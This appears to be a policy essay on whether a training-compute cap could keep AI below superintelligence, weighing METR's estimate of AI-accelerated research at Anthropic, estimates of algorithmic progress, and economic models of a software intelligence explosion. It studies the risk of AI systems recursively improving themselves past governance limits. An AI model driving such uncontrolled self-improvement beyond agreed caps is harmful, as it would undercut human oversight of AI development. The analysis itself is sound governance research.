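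The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's method of combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR found that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its interval makes it look. Other reasonable analyses gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models instead of only Anthropic's, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

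*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Lorica thinks it is unclear how well the estimate applies to more complex real-world work.

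METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that means 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the rise, but it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR offered no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. Kwa's central guess also gives 1.7. This agreement is encouraging because the two estimates start from different data, but both are rough enough that it could easily be a coincidence.

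METR's estimate of a speed-up of about two is more persuasive because it went against the team's expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Readers cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusion, though. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, but it makes designing a cap harder, because the data that would show how fast AI research is going would also help competitors go faster. Even the unredacted version might not settle the matter, since METR adds that much of the hidden evidence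 had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

Brinsa gives an example of what the public was missing. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions are true, but a reader of the public one would hardly have guessed 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold, which its July models had plausibly crossed, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

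### Other reasons for the line to bend

Anthropic's models could have started improving faster without any help from AI. The best alternative explanation comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. The Epoch index for the industry's best models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nearly all of that speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement doubled in late 2025.

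Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same amount, at different times. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to cause it. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling should have a different cause, when it could come from the same improvement in training, made a year later.

This fits parts of METR's own account. METR grants that other causes were probably larger in late 2025. The acceleration also looks smaller when the chart includes all developers, as expected if Anthropic was catching up late. But METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models, and still attributed most of the *current* acceleration to AI. Someone who trusts METR's judgement has reason to give nostalgebraist's explanation less weight, but not to reject it, because outsiders can't check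 what METR saw.

The shape of the line is also disputable. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. On this reading the pace did rise, but by less than METR's central figure. If there had been a jump but no steeper line after it, Anthropic would have made one better model and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks someone could still have argued this from the public models, but not after seeing the results for unreleased models, which METR included.

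Epoch AI looked at the wider field in April 2026 and found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's assessment has the same limitation, since its benchmarks mostly have clear answers.

### No clear speed-up at Google, busy agents at OpenAI

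If AI help nearly doubles the pace of progress at Anthropic, some of the effect should show up at other companies with strong models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on its latest model, found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development end-to-end, and that people remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automatic. "End-to-end" means the whole path from an idea to a better model, so a large gain in one step may not speed up the whole process much if the next step is slow.

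Google's finding and METR's can both be true. Google's models may have helped its researchers less than Claude helped Anthropic's, which would support METR. Or Google may not have had a late training breakthrough to catch up on, which would support nostalgebraist.

OpenAI has published more than either rival about daily work, but less about the overall pace. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers how the company's researchers used agents up to mid-August. By then, agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human staff's working time. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

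The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its compute had grown significantly too. Some teams held regular sessions to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

OpenAI concludes that it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as much as any of its activity figures, because the slowest steps increasingly limit it. The warning is right, so 3.1 agent-days per human day cannot be converted into a speed-up factor. That figure also counts agents that run all night and fail.

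### What the models still can't do alone

OpenAI's success rates are more useful than its running times. In the six months to July, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In newer figures that OpenAI published on 18 November, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They did best at checking on training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time. They succeeded only 25% of the time on complex code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Agents with this record are useful but still need human supervision.

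These results look weak beside the benchmarks. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. According to Favaro and Clark, Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models' research-related abilities were also getting harder to measure.

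Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such projections with the companies' own records. An extrapolation from benchmarks estimated that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. The figures from internal work were about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

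The gap is startling, but some of it is probably an artefact. Nobody could finish some of the real tasks as stated, which lowers the success rate, and Anthropic's models, for which Naam had no comparable data, may be further ahead. Even so, the gap is a strong reason to doubt forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI does in a laboratory. Benchmarks predictably overstate real performance because their tasks are tidy. An agent that works reliably for twelve minutes at a time can still save its user hours a day, but someone has to keep checking on it.

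People also still decide what is worth doing. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Favaro and Clark report large gaps wherever Claude has to use judgement to choose goals. Anthropic staff say that humans have the ideas and the models implement and test them about ten times as fast as before.

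Favaro and Clark doubt that this will slow progress for long. They argue that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. A human who only has to choose directions can steer far more work than before. Their argument has some merit, but they also report that Anthropic now produces so much code that reviewing it has become the bottleneck, and that its staff have more promising ideas than they can pursue. Choosing among a thousand experiments that take little work is harder than choosing among ten that take a lot, and the choice matters more when compute to run them is scarce.

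### How close this comes to "most"

The speed-up gives a rough estimate of AI's share of the research. If AI did half the work instantly, research would go twice as fast. By the same reasoning, a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone means that AI has taken over at least 41% of the work (1 − 1/1.7), and more if its part takes any time. But the pace of research also depends on compute, which AI did not add. Under Greenblatt's rule, a speed-up of 1.7 with compute held fixed requires researchers to get 2.6 times as much done, which means AI does at least 62% of their work. METR's speed-up of 1.4 for all developers, with the same 80% due to AI, gives minimum shares of 24% and 40%.

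The odds are roughly even that AI already does "most" of the research at Anthropic, meaning that it saves people more than half the hours the research used to take. Judging by Google's October report, AI probably does not do most of the research there. Both estimates are for well-specified tasks, and the one for Anthropic depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The estimated share should be lower still if the acceleration came mainly from better reasoning training.

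However, the premise requires the best system that a cap permits, rather than today's models, to do most AI research. The models behind these figures fall well short of the best humans at much intellectual work, and no plausible superintelligence cap would forbid them. A cap at 10²⁸ FLOP would allow a training run about ten times the size of the one that probably produced Mythos Preview. It would be surprising if such a model did a smaller share of the research than today's models do, and the premise would then fail only if larger models don't learn to choose what to study. The evidence on whether they do is thin. It consists largely of Claude's opinions of Claude's suggestions, and Claude mostly didn't prefer those suggestions when the human had already chosen well.

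## Working out how far better algorithms carry a capped model

In the running example, a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP on each training run fails once algorithmic efficiency reaches 100. How soon that happens depends on how fast better algorithms raise effective compute:

E = C × A

E is effective compute, C is training compute, which the cap holds fixed, and A is algorithmic efficiency.

Without a cap, C and A grow together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cautiously estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and better algorithms. Once training runs reach the ceiling, only better algorithms can still raise it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would take about 17 months to get from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.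 A also rises during those months, so its growth towards 100 starts on the day governments sign, long before anyone reaches the ceiling.

### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure A by comparing past models. If a model from 2022 took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a test score and one from 2024 took 10²³ to reach the same score, A rose tenfold in two years.

Many kinds of work raise A. One is designing a new architecture, the layout of the network. After 2017 the Transformer displaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Developers can also improve the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's numbers as it trains, or divide the training budget better between model size and text. In 2022 researchers found that developers had been making models too big and giving them too little text. Cleaning up the text helps too, and Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic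 Progress is Data Progress*, thinks better data explains most of the measured gain. Anson Ho takes this seriously in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. At ten times a year, nearly six years of progress would make the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, and the two designs look too similar to explain a gain that large.

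Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, helps followers and cheats much more than it helps a developer at the ceiling. It can look like the biggest gain of all. In Ho's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. A developer whose best model took 10²⁸ FLOP can use distillation to get nearly the same capability with less compute, but not to surpass that model. Including distillation in an estimate of A will therefore make the cap look weaker than it is.

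### Eight months per doubling

Most discussions of compute caps start from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The data also end before reasoning models arrived, so the figure is best treated as a historical estimate.

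A hundredfold gain is 6.64 doublings, since 2^6.64 is 100. At eight months each, that takes 53 months. If AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, the time shrinks in proportion:

months = 8 × log₂(gap) ÷ speed-up factor

The gap is the compute that superintelligence would take with today's algorithms, divided by the cap.

| Compute superintelligence takes today | Gap | Months at the old pace | Months at a speed-up of 2 | Months at a speed-up of 10 |
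|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 10 | 27 | 13 | 3 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 100 | 53 | 27 | 5 |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 8 |

METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to a factor of two, and nobody has observed a factor near ten. The table assumes that the factor stays constant, so if it rises as the models improve, every entry is too long. The table also assumes that algorithmic efficiency speeds up as much as AI progress in general.

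Each factor of ten in the unknown requirement moves the date by 27 months at the old pace, but by less than three months if progress is ten times faster. A wide margin between the cap and superintelligence therefore delays superintelligence a lot if progress is slow but very little if it is fast, and critics of the cap worry about the fast case.

### Newer estimates, from two months to eighteen

The eight-month figure has some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares it with a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a fourfold gain a year, and with an estimate of a threefold gain a year based on the falling price of open models. All three imply halving times between six and eight months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3.5 times a year. Several other recent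 estimates are much faster or much slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then fitted a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave a k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor depends heavily on k, and the three families of Meta models gave factors ranging from 1 to 50.

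Based on the same data, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute frozen, compared with 0.55 for the best models with compute growing. A gain of 0.55 is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A freeze on compute would thus have left a little over half the progress in place, though the range for the 0.3 estimate is 0.1 to 0.5.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the fastest estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty. For each level of capability, the analysis draws a line through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. For the following year, the author expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to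 200-fold.

As the title says, this is catch-up progress. It measures how little compute followers need to reach a level others have already reached, often with the leaders' outputs to learn from. The figure is useful to a government worried about a small secret project, but it probably overstates how fast a leader held at the ceiling could reach new capabilities. Trends fitted to only a handful of models can also give absurd results. Ho points out that GPT-5 arrived about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

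Ho's best guess is now that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. That is much faster than the estimate he led in 2024. He admits that his guess might change from day to day.

### Efficiency at a fixed size

All these estimates are based on models that were getting bigger as well as better. Some inventions save more compute the larger the model, so after developers adopt one, measured efficiency keeps rising as they scale up, even without new inventions. That part of the rise would end under a cap, so the estimates can overstate how far better algorithms would carry a capped model.

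*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much compute the main innovations of the past decade save by training small models with and without them. Most of the innovations cut compute needs by less than a factor of two each, and by less than a factor of ten together, at every size tested. The saving from switching from LSTM to Transformer grew with performance. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher level. Extrapolated to the size of 2023 models, the switch accounts for a factor of 352, and a better split between model size and training text accounts for another 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale. The total explained gain is 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023.

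*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies this to training caps. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, compared with about every 7 months along the path developers actually took. Forethought worked from an earlier version of the study, so the exact numbers may have shifted. Still, a cap would hold roughly twice as long as the historical trend implies. Even the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the arrival of the Transformer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that changes whose benefit doesn't depend on size add only about 9% a year. At that pace, a hundredfold gain would take half a century.

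In a more direct experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained models on every combination of yearly model recipes and yearly data collections from 2019 to 2025, using no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data raised efficiency by a factor of 12 over the period, and better model recipes raised it by a factor of 3.7. When the two were measured together, efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.57 a year, which means it doubled every 18 months.

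| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Catch-up, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2.0 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Best models, 38 benchmarks | 6× | 2.6 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 4.4 |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5× | 5.0 |
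| Gundlach and colleagues | Explained gains, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 6.2 |
| Forethought | Compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9× | 7.2 |
| Patel and Han | Compute fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 10.2 |

The fixed-size estimates measure the right thing, but at too small a size. The cap in the example is a billion times larger than the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment. Forethought also gives an argument in the opposite direction. If each scale opens up its own pool of possible improvements, nobody has explored the pool at 10²⁸ FLOP, and it could be richer than the old ones. The fixed-size experiments also leave out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

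A sensible planning range for a capped leader is therefore about two to seven years at the old pace, and the short end is more likely than it first appears from the table. Almost all the data come from before AI did much of the research, so it is fair to divide these times by a speed-up factor. A factor of two gives a range of one to three and a half years.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, uses estimates of algorithmic progress of 3 to 60 times a year and concludes that governments would probably need some limits on AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. That conclusion is too pessimistic for the example, unless the gap is small or AI research has sped up a great deal. But Barnett's longer-run worry, that a small cluster nobody monitors might one day be enough, applies at any steady rate of progress, although a slower rate would postpone the problem.

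### Why the ceiling barely slows the search

Barnett also wrote *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the study in which he predicts that compute caps will do little to slow the search for better algorithms. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the compute used to train its models and the speed of the chips they ran on.

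The original Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The entry that used the most compute, a way of training a model to predict several words at once, took 3.85 × 10²³. Nine of the 36 entries took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need no full training run to check. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, in one case the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

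Barnett then counted which innovations would have fitted under various caps. Limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the list, and so would limiting them to eight H100 chips. He thinks even this overstates the effect, because researchers with limited compute would run smaller trials and stop the unpromising ones sooner. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would have ruled out nothing on the list, since the innovation that used the most compute took one 26,000th of that.

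The compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5 times a year, though, leaving out innovations that took a negligible amount. If that trend continued, the median innovation would need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level could slow progress. On the same trend, the median would not reach 10²⁸ FLOP until about 2038.

One objection is that the innovations on the list may be the ones that took little compute to find. Barnett counted the compute in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later checks that an idea works at full scale. He also couldn't see the internal work of closed laboratories such as OpenAI. Ho cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good in small trials and then disappoint in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some ideas look poor in small trials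 but would work well in large ones. Researchers who can't run large trials would never find them.

This is a serious objection to a low cap. It is much weaker against a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, because cost would limit the size of trials before the law did.

### Gains after training

The second way past the cap is to improve a model after its main training run. Ho's survey finds that a single post-training technique typically improves a model by the same amount as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute. Early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about ten times more training compute on science and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts that as a step as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

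It also notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was the better model, so an inspector who ranked the two by total training FLOP would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 higher.

One more technique worth a factor of ten would cut the gap in the example from 100 to 10, and the time needed to close it at the old pace from 53 months to 27. Such gains may also come regularly. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at a factor of three a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by roughly three a year for pre-training gives nine, close to Ho's best guess of ten. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the eight-month figure leaves out much of the progress.

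Developers have spent much less compute on post-training than on pre-training, so even a ceiling that counts both leaves plenty of room for it. The share is growing, and as it grows such a ceiling will restrict post-training more. (Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit on post-training.)

A cap on training compute doesn't limit how long a model reasons, but longer reasoning takes more compute to run. On many benchmarks, each equal gain in score might require ten times as many words of reasoning. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much to train it. If the reverse also held, a developer with a hundredth of the training compute it needed could make up for it by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. For a few thousand important questions about AI research, that would take little compute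 in total.

The exchange may not go that far, because longer reasoning helps a model make better use of what it has learned but doesn't reliably supply an ability the model lacks altogether. Barnett treats running a model for longer as a separate way to scale that may force governments to monitor how people use finished models. He adds that if a dangerous amount of reasoning takes a large cluster, inspectors will probably be watching that cluster already. That helps against small groups, but it doesn't stop a leading developer from using its own legal, inspected cluster to run a permitted system on AI research all day.

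### What could stop the trend

Good data may run out. Patel and Han note that most of the collections they tested are better selections from the same scrapes of the web, and nobody can keep improving the selection forever. Text written by models might fill the gap, but Patel and Han did not test it. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room for nearly everything. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. Automated research could also help. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training on one selection after another and keeping the best.

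A shortage of compute for experiments would also slow progress. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. That model includes compute for research as well as for training, so a cap only on individual training runs would slow progress less.

Algorithmic efficiency may not improve smoothly. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, they got a factor of 7.9, where multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so small improvements partly overlap. Most of the gain came from two changes in a decade. Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found more of them, though he doesn't rule out that automated researchers would do better. If he is right, efficiency under a cap might improve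 slowly for years and then jump when someone finds an advance comparable to the Transformer. An expert panel that lowered the cap in line with measured progress would react to such a jump too late.

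## Judging whether the speed-up feeds on itself

If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then held steady, a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would take half as long, and governments could plan for that. The case against a superintelligence cap is much stronger if the speed-up keeps growing because each better model does more of the work on the next one. Whether the speed-up keeps growing depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how much AI researchers can achieve without more chips for experiments.

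### The feedback model

Most estimates use a model of innovation that the economist Chad Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are among those who apply it to AI. In a common form, the equation is:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is research labour, such as the number of people working on better algorithms. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work side by side. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the work done at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes the same staff twice as long as the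 one before.

With human researchers, L grows only as fast as laboratories hire, but with AI researchers it can grow as algorithms improve. If a laboratory's chips run a million copies of a model, and better algorithms halve the computing each copy needs, the same chips can run two million. L then rises in step with A, and the additional researchers raise A further.

The AI workforce could also be huge from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI researchers cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million, but the estimate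 could be ten times too high or too low.

The loop speeds up if r, which is λ divided by β, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose that λ is 1 and that each doubling of efficiency gives the laboratory twice as many researchers. If r is 1.4, each doubling is 1.64 times as hard as the last, so it takes only 82% as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling is 2.7 times as hard as the last, so it takes about 35% longer even with twice as many researchers.

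| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth | Months to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 143 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 53 |
| 1.4 | 8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 33 |

Progress could be fast even if r is below 1, because the pace of research would jump when AI first takes it over. The table leaves out this jump. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that it would raise the pace to between 2 and 32 times that of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. At eight times the table's pace, a hundredfold gain would take 18 months at r = 0.7 and about four months at r = 1.4. If the gap is only a hundredfold, the initial jump matters at least as much as whether progress then accelerates.

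### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of efficiency. If doubling the effort doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to approximate effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, but 0.38 to 2.71 for one of the other fields.

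Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged these results. They got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. This assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows progress. Taken literally, a λ of 1.4 also means that doubling the number of researchers gets 2.6 times as much done, which is hard to believe. The high estimate may come from using papers to measure effort. If λ is really 1 or less, the same r gives a milder acceleration, like the one in the table.

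Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by what OpenAI spent between 2022 and 2025. In natural logarithms, its compute spending grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by about 0.85. Compute took roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so total effort grew by about 1.15. Efficiency grew by about 1.1, which makes r about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also drew on and which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

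Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited compute and for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous. They think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump. Their scenario starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and compute stays constant from then on. They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years would.

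These odds are bad for the cap in the running example. Davidson and Houlden count a year of progress as a tenfold rise in effective compute, so a 100-fold gap is two years of progress. On their numbers, a capped developer that had fully automated its research would more likely than not close the gap within a year. Fundamental limits on efficiency probably wouldn't prevent this. For a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, they estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They say that their estimate of the room for improvement beyond that point is mostly guesswork, and that they don't put much faith in any of their exact numbers.

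A cap should lower r, because the estimates come from years when training runs were growing fast, as Chan and colleagues point out. By Forethought's figures, efficiency grows only a little over half as fast when the size of runs is fixed. Since r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.65 and 1. But the estimates leave out most post-training gains, and a few brilliant researchers may achieve more than many mediocre ones, both of which would raise r. For a developer that has reached the cap, r seems about as likely to be above 1 as below it.

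### A faster pace without a runaway

The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic does not mean that r is above 1, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and AI can speed up research without being able to sustain an acceleration alone. Cunningham and colleagues call the stronger condition self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if staff and compute stopped growing.

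According to a September calculation, the acceleration in AI research sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes that research at least 15% more productive. The researchers estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of their own gains, and they think it has been rising. The 9% may be too high because it relies on self-reports, and the 15% also rests on rough inputs. Still, the calculation is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the feedback loop, and the researchers found no runaway acceleration yet.

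The threshold also assumes that the next model can do the same kinds of work as the last, only better. But if a system can't choose a research direction, running a million copies of it won't add that ability. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which gives more research per chip, from capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, the ones left to people slow down the rest. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes this slowdown, but they know of no data showing which tasks will stay hard to automate.

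Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, and by the fifth or sixth round at r = 1.4 a doubling takes about that long. A laboratory could keep improving one model through post-training, or use its efficiency gains to finish runs sooner instead of making the model better. It is unclear how much either would help.

### Experiments need chips

The equation also leaves out experiment compute, which is a more serious omission. If that compute is fixed, adding researchers eventually stops speeding up progress, just as hiring more bakers eventually stops increasing the output of a bakery with one oven.

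To include this, economists replace L in the first equation with a combined research input, F, which depends on both labour and experiment compute:

F = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, a is the weight given to labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. At ρ = 1 the two are fully interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas one that Kwa used to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. Below 0, a shortage of either one limits how much the other can contribute.

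With a = 0.5, ρ = −1 and K = 1, F is 2L/(L + 1). If today's labour is 1, F rises from 1 today to 1.8 with 9 times the labour and 1.98 with 99 times. F stays below 2 however much labour is added and however clever the AI researchers are.

| ρ | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could reach | Months to a hundredfold gain with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
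| −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 27 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 11 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 | 5 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit | 2 |

At the old pace, a hundredfold gain takes 53 months. The last column shows that time divided by the research input. These times are likely too short, because the calculation ignores ideas getting harder to find and because the old pace relied on compute that grew every year.

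Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives economists' estimates of ρ for other industries, which range from −1.2 to −0.15, with −0.4 for American manufacturing. If AI research were like manufacturing, it could speed up at most about sixfold without more chips. The cap in the example would still fail, since a hundredfold gain could arrive within a year.

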